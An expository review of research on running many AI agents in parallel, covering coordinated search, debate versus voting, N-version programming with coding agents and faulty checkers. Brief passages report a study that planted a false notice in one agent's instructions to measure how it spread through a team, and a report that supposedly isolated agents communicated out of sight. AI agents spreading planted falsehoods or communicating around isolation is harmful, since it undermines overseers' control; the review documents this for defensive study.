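Some tasks, such as making a program faster, have a score to improve instead of a test to pass. An agent that works on one of these for hours tends to settle on a single approach and make small changes to it. In *SWARMRESEARCH*, Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) suggest that this happens because the agent's context fills up with the history of its current approach, and because the agent keeps only the best version of the program and so loses the alternatives.

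The SwarmResearch system keeps the alternatives on separate branches, which are parallel versions of the code in the version-control program git. A coordinating agent typically starts four to eight search agents at a time and chooses which version each one starts from. Search agents called explorers start with an empty context, so past attempts don't anchor them. Others, called optimizers, inherit the whole conversation of the agent whose version they continue, so their context includes the refinements that have already failed. Each search agent returns a summary and a score, and only the coordinator receives all of them. It can then put more agents on a promising branch or start some again from the original program.

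The coordinator can make the agents too similar. When it prescribed specific ideas, it could get stuck on one family of ideas and pass it on to the agents. Virk and colleagues therefore told it to steer the agents without suggesting particular solutions. Without this instruction, it also tended to move every agent onto the best approach so far.

A test on 15 optimisation tasks compared SwarmResearch with CORAL, a system in which four agents share their notes. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.6 and had $50 per task. SwarmResearch scored higher on ten tasks, equally on two and lower on three, although several of the differences were tiny. Its typical attempt changed about three times as many lines of code as CORAL's, which suggests that it tried bigger changes of approach. In CORAL, every agent sees the best solution so far and tends to abandon its own direction for it. This can help when a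 good approach mainly needs refining. On a competition problem about stacking boxes, CORAL scored 2,618 and SwarmResearch 1,992. Each system ran only once per task, so luck may have decided some of the results.

The clearest example of how a fresh start can help comes from a longer test with Claude Opus 4.8, where the task was to speed up a language model's output. After about 12 hours, SwarmResearch's program ran 4.58 times as fast as ordinary generation, CORAL's 2.26 times and a single agent's 1.80 times. The biggest improvement came from processing several requests together, which the 23rd search agent introduced after starting again from the original program. By then, earlier agents had put a lot of work into other ideas. SwarmResearch's program was less accurate than ordinary generation, at 60.6% compared with 65.8%, mostly because more of its answers ran past the length limit.

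The best number of agents to run in parallel depends on the task. Virk and colleagues divided 60 attempts by a cheaper model in five ways, from five agents making 12 attempts each to 30 agents making two each. The best number of agents ranged from five to 20 across five tasks. A coordinator that only chose the starting version for each attempt beat the best fixed arrangement on four of the five tasks. The coordinator was a stronger model than the agents it directed, which may explain part of the gain. In the fixed arrangements, agents that could see one another's past versions did better than fully isolated ones, so some sharing helps when the aim is the best possible score.

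Evolutionary search uses an algorithm in place of the coordinator. The software picks an earlier program as the parent, a model writes a changed version, and an evaluator scores it. The software keeps the good versions and repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, chooses which programs to develop further with an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into groups by their characteristics and keeps the best one in each group. For example, two programs for planning delivery routes might use different methods and score 80 and 65. A search that keeps only the best program would discard the second, but MAP-Elites keeps both if they belong to different groups. A later change might then raise the second program's score to 90.

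SwarmResearch scored higher than EvoX, a newer evolutionary system, on 12 of the 15 tasks. But the EvoX runs cost only $23.50 per task on average, and on some problems EvoX did worse with Claude than its developers had reported with GPT-5, so the result is weak evidence against evolutionary search in general.

Programs in an evolving population are also less independent than separate attempts. They inherit mistakes from common ancestors, and one evaluator scores them all. If that evaluator times programs on only a few inputs, every lineage may specialise in those inputs.

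### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Several agents can also share one large project, as long as they find different things to do. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in its own container, an isolated software environment, and merged its changes into a shared copy when it finished a task.

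To claim a task, an agent added a small text file with the task's name to the shared copy. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. The project had no coordinator, and the agents communicated only through the shared code and the notes and claims stored with it. Some had special roles, such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or writing documentation. For quick checks, each agent ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. It used the same sample every time, so it could notice when it had broken something. Other agents used different samples, so together they covered more of the tests.

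At first, the work was easy to divide because many separate tests were failing and each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting it to build a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis.

Then the agents started building the Linux kernel, the operating system's central part, and got stuck. Building the kernel is one huge task rather than hundreds of separate ones. Running 16 agents no longer helped, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes.

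Carlini solved this with GCC, a trusted C compiler. His new test software compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its share correctly. If the kernel failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow down the cause. The agents now worked on different files and found different bugs, and eventually their compiler could handle every file.

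Suppose 20 of the kernel's files each trigger a bug. If every agent tests the whole kernel, they all encounter the same 20 files. If each agent instead tests a random 5% of the kernel's files, it gets one of these 20 on average, and any two agents share one only about 5% of the time. About 36% of the random selections contain none of the 20, and the agent then has to draw again.

Random selections work less well for bugs that appear only when the agents' compiler handles two particular files together. In this example, only about one selection in 400 would contain both files. Carlini found pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed another search technique to locate them.

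The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has about 100,000 lines and can build a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, though on one of them it still relies on GCC for an early stage of startup. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable, and new features often broke existing ones.

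This is weak evidence that 16 agents are better than one, because it is a developer's account of its own model and Carlini didn't compare the team with a single agent on the same budget. The change at the kernel stage is more informative, because the same number of agents made progress again once the tests directed them to different parts of the problem.

### Communication spreads facts and mistakes

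Agents that tell each other what they are doing can avoid duplicate work, but their messages also pass on errors. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's instructions, then counted how many agents in the team relied on it. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent eventually relied on the notice. Making an agent a reviewer didn't reliably stop the spread.

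Their model treats each message as a chance to pass on the falsehood. Let $s_j$ be the probability that agent $j$ already relies on it, and let $\kappa$ be the probability that a message from a misled agent misleads the reader. An agent that doesn't yet rely on the falsehood will adopt it in the next round with probability

$$1-\prod_j(1-\kappa s_j)$$

where the product covers every agent whose messages it reads. For teams in which all the agents write to one another, Xie and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ at 0.37. One misled colleague then misleads an agent 37% of the time in each round, and three do so 75% of the time. The three messages may look like independent confirmation, although they all go back to the same notice.

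How far the falsehood spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks, a central agent directs the others. When the researchers planted the falsehood in the central agent, it reached the whole team, but when they planted it in one of the workers, the infection rate was only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. Models are trained to follow their instructions, so a falsehood planted in those instructions probably spreads more easily than an ordinary mistake in a message.

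Isolating agents can prevent this spread, but engineers need to verify that the isolation works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating. One simple check is to put a unique piece of text in each agent's workspace and search the other agents' logs for it.

Isolated agents also need a good way to combine their work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Each team had about as many tokens in total as the single agent, so each member had fewer. In the isolated design, the software joined the agents' outputs together without a vote or a check.

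| Design | Tasks solved | Extra turns | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Isolated agents, outputs joined | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Agents with a coordinator | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and messages between agents | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work their errors and coordination failures cause. It can't mean 17 times as many failed tasks, because a single agent already fails on 53% of them. The success rates in the table imply that the isolated design failed on 1.18 times as many tasks as a single agent, and the other designs on 0.98 to 1.03 times as many. Once Kim and colleagues took other properties of the designs into account, error amplification by itself didn't significantly predict success. The poor result for isolated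 agents is a reason not to merge unchecked work, but it doesn't apply to isolated attempts followed by a vote or a reliable test.

Results varied widely between the tasks behind these averages. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. The agents could investigate news, company filings and business operations separately, and the coordinator combined their findings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the coordinator lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary. It also used up tokens on messages.

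Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended not to help on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This result applies to teams on a fixed budget, not to running extra complete attempts with a reliable checker.

### Debate compared with independent samples

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After one or more rounds, the system usually takes a vote. Debate often beats a single answer, but it uses several times as many model calls, so a fair test compares it with independent answers generated using the same total compute.

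*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares debate with a vote over independent answers, using small models. Three agents debated for three rounds, giving nine answers in all. Their accuracy was higher than a single agent's by 3.3 points on grade-school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on commonsense questions. But a vote over nine independent answers did about as well as the debate on mathematics and general knowledge, and 2.3 points better on commonsense questions.

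Most of the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In a test with ten teams of mixed models, average accuracy was 84.6% after one round and 87.2% after two, and further rounds added nothing. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams corrected it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Agents that start with different errors therefore seem to benefit more from discussion, although discussion still didn't beat independent answers at the same cost.

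Some of the apparent benefit of debate comes from having a second chance to think. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debating agents with agents that revised their answers alone. On difficult general-knowledge questions, the agents working alone did at least as well for all three models tested. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting by a small margin on average. Debate corrected some answers that the vote got wrong but spoiled others that the vote got right.

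Two earlier studies favour debate more clearly. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to work out product features that a listing implies but doesn't state. With ten model calls for each method, debate was right 87.9% of the time, a majority vote 86.7% and a single answer 85.7%. The lead over voting is small, and debating agents must read each other's answers, so their ten calls probably cost more. *RedDebate* (2025) found that debate made answers safer than independent sampling or self-criticism did. It measured how often a model gave a harmful answer, so the result may not carry over to questions with one correct answer.

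Agents that use tools could gain more from communicating, because each may discover facts that the others lack. *ExComm* tested this with four Gemini agents. Average accuracy was 39.8% when the agents worked in isolation, 41.0% when they shared all their progress in a debate, and 46.2% when a coordinator sent them only targeted corrections and changes of plan. The debating agents also wrote more similar text than the coordinated agents did.

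These comparisons mostly score a single final answer. When a checker is available, an engineer should test the answers before the agents discuss them. If three agents answer 12, 15 and 15, and the correct answer is 12, the checker would accept the first agent's answer, but after a debate all three might answer 15.

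## Experiments that compare the kinds of variation

Most experiments described so far test a single method, and their models and tasks differ, so they don't show which kind of variation best makes attempts fail differently. A few experiments give the same programming tasks to several models, in several languages or with several prompts, and count how often the resulting programs fail on the same inputs. They build on work from the 1980s with human programmers.

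### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program because a common set might have filtered out shared faults.

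All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a trusted reference program. If program $i$ fails at rate $p_i$ and failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j)$$

This predicts about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, according to a recount in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

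About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. In one case, programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the angle between the other two is then either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37. A shared mistake doesn't always make programs fail on the same inputs, however. In another case, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results when numbers are rounded. Each failed on between 71 and 206 inputs, but the fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

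Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs on average, while a vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed on about one.

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped introduce N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had followed no strict development process, that the testing was inadequate, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. They also said their own experiment, with six programs and a 64-page specification, had found hardly any identical faults.

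In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, since different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They added that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and so left less room for variety. Their best reply is a NASA experiment that produced 20 programs by a method close to the one the critics recommended. Its results also led to rejecting the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

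Knight and Leveson's critics were partly right that the development process matters. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Cai and colleagues in which better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures greatly reduced joint failures. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that failures were not independent for their particular problem.

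### The same specification with coding agents

In an earlier system, *Galapagos* (2024), a model wrote variants of an existing program, and software proved them equivalent. Such variants share any mistake in the original, so they mainly protect against faults introduced later, such as compiler bugs. To find out whether AI-written programs contain different mistakes, researchers need programs written from a specification.

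Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 launch specification to five agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. They used 23 models and asked each for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, for 69 combinations. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Most of the others produced no usable program or one that crashed.

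On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The gap is wider within a single language. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected. Shape of Code gives slightly different counts for each language but reaches the same conclusion.

Most of the joint failures come from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. If the limit is 6, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit.

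Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared faults to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake seems to come from difficulty rather than ambiguity, since the condition has only one correct reading. They also found an ambiguity in how to compare an angle with a limit, where two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding.

Changing the language or the agent system did little to prevent identical failures. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 55% of those in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 63% of those in the same language. The figures were 55% for pairs from different agent systems and 65% for pairs from the same system. Each combination ran only once, so these small differences could be due to chance.

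### Where the gain from voting came from

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The average for single programs is misleading, because one program failed on 10,469 inputs and caused 56% of all failures. Without that program, the average falls from 387 to 173 before any vote. Voting among the remaining 47 programs would lower the average only to between 123 and 136, depending on whether the excluded program has the shared circle fault.

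The published totals exactly fit one pattern, in which eighteen programs fail on the same 419 inputs, two programs both fail on ten others, and every other failure affects only one program. This pattern makes it possible to calculate which failures the vote removed.

| Failures | Average for one program | Average for a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 inputs that defeat 18 programs | 157 | 131 |
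| On the ten inputs that defeat two programs | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| On inputs that defeat only one program | 230 | 0 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed every failure that affected a single program but only a sixth of those from the large shared fault. A randomly chosen program has that fault 37.5% of the time, and at least two programs in a random group of three have it 31% of the time. When that happens, the vote fails on all 419 inputs. Larger votes would help because the faulty programs are a minority, but the improvement would be slow. A vote of five would fail on these inputs 27% of the time, and a vote of all 48 programs would never fail on them.

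Voting did protect against an unlucky choice of program. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419. But all 11 Codex programs that passed the first tests handled the million inputs without a failure, so an engineer who had compared the agent systems first could have used one of those programs without voting.

### Measuring overlap across twelve models

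Results from a single specification can't show which kind of variation helps most in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. The models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust under three prompt styles: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five samples per combination produced about 200,000 programs, and the researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests.

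For each problem, they compared two programs at a time by the tests they failed. Suppose the problem has $T$ tests, programs $i$ and $j$ fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of them, and both fail the same $O_{ij}$ tests. If the failures fell on tests at random, the expected overlap would be $F_iF_j/T$. The overlap statistic is the difference between the real and expected overlap, measured in standard deviations:

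$$Z_{ij}=\frac{O_{ij}-F_iF_j/T}{\sqrt{\dfrac{F_iF_j(T-F_i)(T-F_j)}{T^2(T-1)}}}$$

If two programs each fail four of ten tests, they would share 1.6 failures on average by chance. $Z$ is 3 if they fail the same four tests, and close to zero if they share one or two failures.

The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and the overlap was significantly greater than chance for 66% of pairs. Part of this excess arises because the calculation treats all tests as equally hard, although some are harder than others. The average rose to 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more alike on difficult inputs.

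That rise is smaller than it looks, because $Z$ depends on the number of tests, $T$. It equals $\sqrt{T-1}$ times the ordinary correlation between the two programs' pass-or-fail records. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases. An average $Z$ of 2.04 over ten tests corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68, and 3.39 over 21 tests to about 0.77. If the three basic tests used for filtering were taken out of the ten, leaving seven, the first correlation would be 0.83 and the rise would disappear. The evidence that edge cases increase overlap is therefore weak.

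Comparisons on the same tests don't have this problem. On ordinary tests, $Z$ was 0.36 lower for programs from different models than for programs from the same model. Using different prompt styles lowered it by only 0.03. The average $Z$ was 2.34 for two Python programs and 1.88 for a Python program paired with a Java program.

### How much of the possible gain a vote achieves

Nogueira and colleagues also measured what the overlap costs a vote. They first calculated how reliable a vote would be if its members' failures fell on tests independently. They then divided the gain that voting really produced by the gain that independence would have produced, and called the result redundancy effectiveness:

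$$\text{effectiveness}=\frac{\text{vote's reliability}-\text{average reliability of its members}}{\text{reliability under independence}-\text{average reliability of its members}}$$

Reliability here means the share of cases in which a program, or a vote, passes every test for a problem. Suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests. None passes every test, so their average reliability is zero. If their failures were independent, the majority vote would pass any one test 97.2% of the time and all ten tests 75% of the time. If the vote actually passes all ten in 30% of such groups, the effectiveness is 0.30/0.75, or 0.40.

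Average reliability rose from 88% for one program to 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. The effectiveness was 0.43 for three and 0.44 for five, so a vote of five would have reached roughly 95% if the programs had failed independently. The 88% figure is puzzling, because only 68% of the programs that survived the filter passed every test. The reliability calculation may have left out the edge cases, in which case the real gain from voting could be larger or smaller.

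The next table shows what happens when all the members of a vote share one property while the others can vary.

| What the members share | Effectiveness, vote of three | Effectiveness, vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| The language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| The prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Using only one model loses more of the gain than using only one language, and using only one prompt style loses hardly any. For all twelve models, a three-program vote helped more when the other programs came from other models than when they came from the same model. The prompt result applies to general styles, since none of the three prompts required a particular algorithm, the kind of change that made a difference in the experiments on prompts.

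Votes within one model were nevertheless more reliable in absolute terms, at 92% with three members and 94% with five, compared with 90% and 91% for mixed votes. This happens because a model with more surviving programs supplies a disproportionate share of the single-model groups. Suppose model A has 80 programs that survive the filter, nearly all correct, and model B has 20, many of them faulty. There are 82,160 ways to choose three programs from A and only 1,140 ways to choose three from B, so almost 99% of the single-model groups consist of A's programs. Every mixed group contains at least one program from B. The programs in single-model groups are therefore more reliable on average before voting, but voting improves reliability less than it does in mixed groups.

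Effectiveness alone is a poor guide to which models to combine, because an engineer cares about the final reliability. The most effective pair, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.59 in votes of three and 0.69 in votes of five. No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 98%, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, reached 97%. In one pair of weak models, a vote of five was less reliable than its members were on average.

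The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. One problem asked which values on a grid were connected. For this problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, which was that they relied on totals such as the size of the grid instead of the arrangement of its values. In another problem, many programs used a slow loop where a direct formula would do, and all of these timed out on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none of them.

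The 16 patterns show that the same fault can affect different tests, as the cosine fault did in 1986. When this happens, a vote can still succeed on many inputs, but an engineer who sees different failures in a small set of tests can't conclude that the programs have different weaknesses.

### Pairing human-written with AI-written programs

People and AI models may fail on different inputs. Almeida and colleagues tested this on three small programming problems. They used thousands of human-written programs submitted to a contest website before language models were in common use, and generated others with 14 models in C, C++, Java and Pascal. Their system runs two programs and fails only when both fail, so it corresponds to two attempts with a perfect checker.

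They measured the benefit by dividing the average failure rate of one program by the failure rate of a pair. If a typical program fails once in 10,000 inputs and failures are independent, a pair fails once in 100 million, so the benefit is a factor of 10,000. To compare people and models fairly, they removed the least reliable programs from each group until the average failure rates matched.

| Problem and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | Independence |
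|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, one in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, one in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

In the first problem, a program computes the longest sequence that a simple arithmetic rule produces from a range of starting numbers. In the second, it decides whether one number divides the factorial of another. Mixed pairs did best on both, though on the second they failed together about 250 times as often as independence would predict. For some groups of programs on the first problem, mixed pairs failed together less often than independence would predict, which Littlewood and Miller's theory allows when two methods have opposite weaknesses.

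The different weaknesses show up in individual tests. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests for the first problem, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. On the third problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, human programs mostly did well, but AI programs failed nearly all tests, possibly because they didn't print the answer in the exact format required.

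The very large factors should be treated with caution. With 5,000 tests, any program that fails has a failure rate of at least one in 5,000. If the average rate is one in 100,000, at most one program in 20 has a fault, and the result depends on those few programs. Pairing human programs with those from smaller open models gave a factor of more than 2.9 million on the first problem. Almeida and colleagues call this deceptive, because the human program supplies nearly all of the pair's reliability.

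The same caution applies to their results on programming language. On the first problem, at an average failure rate of one in 20,000, pairing AI programs in C++ and Java improved reliability by a factor of 44,378, compared with about 4,790 for two from the general pool. Nogueira and colleagues found only a moderate benefit from changing the language, and their result is the better guide because it covers 224 problems instead of three and doesn't depend on a few rare faults.

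Higher temperatures also made AI programs fail more differently from one another. On Factovisors, pairs generated at temperature 1.5 had the largest improvement, a factor of 4.73. But the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at temperature 0.5 to 1,964 at 1.5. Temperature made no difference to pairs of one human and one AI program.

### Whether stronger models fail more alike

Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlap less with those of other models. This seems to contradict two other studies. Kim and colleagues found that stronger models make more similar mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same.

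The measures differ. Kim and colleagues count how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, while the overlap statistic ignores what the wrong output is. Goel and colleagues use a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

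These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. The table compares two invented pairs of models on 100 questions with four options each.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each model gets wrong | 50 | 10 |
| Questions both get wrong | 35 | 2 |
| Same wrong option when both are wrong | 14 of 35 (40%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| CAPA, using only the chosen options | 0.24 | 0.14 |

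The stronger pair is more alike by Kim and colleagues' measure but less alike by the other two, so the choice of measure could explain why Nogueira and Kim reached different conclusions. It can't easily explain the disagreement with Goel and colleagues, who found more similar mistakes among stronger models using CAPA, which corrects for accuracy. They also report consistent trends with alternative measures.

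A better explanation is that Kim and Goel compared results across questions, while Nogueira and colleagues compared results across tests within a problem. Suppose two strong models both fail the same problem and solve all the others. On that problem, one model's program fails on very large inputs and the other's on empty ones. The models' failures coincide completely when compared by problem, even though their programs fail different tests. Strong models could therefore fail on the same tasks and still produce programs that fail on different inputs.

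The type of task probably matters too. Weak models share simple programming mistakes, such as the slow loop, that strong models avoid. Multiple-choice tests contain tempting options and faulty answer keys, which strong models can't avoid as easily. But the pattern also appears outside multiple choice. When Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, the more accurate models made more similar errors, measured against people's ratings.

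The results also depend on which models are compared. Nogueira and colleagues averaged each strong model's overlap with all the others, most of which were weaker. Their most reliable pair of strong models achieved only moderate effectiveness. Kim's and Goel's results are more relevant to an engineer choosing two leading models to answer the same questions, while Nogueira's are more relevant to one combining the outputs of two programs on every input.

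### Methods missing from the comparisons

None of these experiments divided the work into parts. The launch program would suit this, since its 15 conditions could go to separate agents, with a separate vote on each condition. The closest evidence comes from the 1986 programs. Critics suggested voting on each of the 241 output values separately instead of on the whole output, and Knight and Leveson report that this gave identical results. But each programmer had written the whole program, so the test provides little evidence about dividing the writing.

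The experiments also didn't assign strategies. A model asked for an unconventional solution may still choose the usual method. For the circle conditions, an engineer could tell one agent to use a formula and another to search for the centre that minimizes the distance to the farthest point. The search finds the smallest circle directly, so a correct version would avoid the mistake that 18 programs seem to have shared. It is unknown whether assigning methods makes failures differ more than changing the model does.

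All the programs were short. Those from 1986 had 327 to 1,004 lines, and contest problems usually need fewer. Long agent tasks add failures that these experiments can't produce, such as losing track of earlier work or damaging files that later steps need. Different models might share more or fewer of those failures.

Every program in each comparison also came from the same specification. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect that a shared specification causes shared mistakes, but no known published study tests this. Researchers could test it by giving some agents a second specification, written by a different person from the same list of needs, and comparing joint failures within and between the two groups.

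## Choosing among the attempts

Varied attempts are useful only if the system can pick out a correct one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%.

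The vote was more accurate than the average model, which was right on 74.6% of the questions, but less accurate than each of the four best models. Weaker models could outvote those four because their errors coincided. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A system's accuracy is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{right answer returned})=P(\text{some attempt is right})\times P(\text{the rule picks it}\mid\text{some attempt is right})$$

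For the Colombian vote, this is 98.4% × 85.7% = 84.3%. More variety usually raises the first factor, but it can lower the second.

The 98.4% overstates what a better rule could recover. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. On 27 of the 305 questions, at most three models were right, fewer than guessing would give on average. Counting those 27 as failures lowers the 98.4% to 91.1%, barely above the best model's score. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no rule can recover the missing answers without labelled data, but they tested only a plain majority vote.

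Retrying one model can leave a larger gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Llama 3 8B reaches 98% coverage on 128 mathematics problems, but the accuracy of a majority vote over its answers stays near 43%.

### A checker that passes some wrong answers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*, showed that a faulty checker limits what retries can achieve. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is right, $\tau$ the share of right attempts that the checker accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. If the system returns the first accepted attempt, the chance that it has returned a right one after $N$ attempts is

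$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}\left(1-\bigl(1-\tau p-f(1-p)\bigr)^N\right)$$

The fraction is the share of accepted attempts that are right, and the part in large brackets is the chance that the checker has accepted at least one attempt. Making more attempts raises only that chance.

Suppose the checker accepts every right attempt and 2% of wrong ones. If 5% of attempts are right, then out of 1,000 attempts it accepts 50 right ones and 19 wrong ones, so 72% of accepted attempts are right. If only 0.1% are right, it accepts one right attempt and about 20 wrong ones, so under 5% are right.

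| Attempts | Coverage, 5% right | Right answer returned, 5% right | Coverage, 0.1% right | Right answer returned, 0.1% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 37.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 72.4% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 72.5% | 63.2% | 4.8% |

With few attempts, the faulty checker does almost as well as a perfect one. After 1,000 attempts at the harder task, coverage is 63%, but the system returns a wrong answer 95% of the time.

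When a workload contains both kinds of task, accepted answers become less reliable as the number of attempts grows. If the two kinds are equally common, 57% of answers accepted on the first attempt are right. With up to 1,000 attempts per task, only 39% of accepted answers are right, because the system now returns an answer to nearly every hard task as well.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval. They used the benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to decide which programs were really correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers and still passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

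They also penalized wrong answers. If the penalty is $c$ times the value of a right answer, returning accepted answers is worthwhile only if more than $c/(1+c)$ of them are right. At $c=4$ the threshold is 80%, so returning the answers accepted by the checker in the example would do more harm than good, even on the easier task. At this penalty, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of the four models whose curves they compared, even if attempts were free.

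Retries may therefore never make a weak model as accurate as a strong one. If 72% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct and a strong model is right 80% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can't catch up no matter how many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that, even with retries, could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* repeated the measurement with 17 models and found that stronger models' wrong programs pass the original tests more often. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, then at those pass rates 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's. But an engineer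 who switches to a stronger model can't assume that the checker's old error rate still applies. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the rates for current models may differ.

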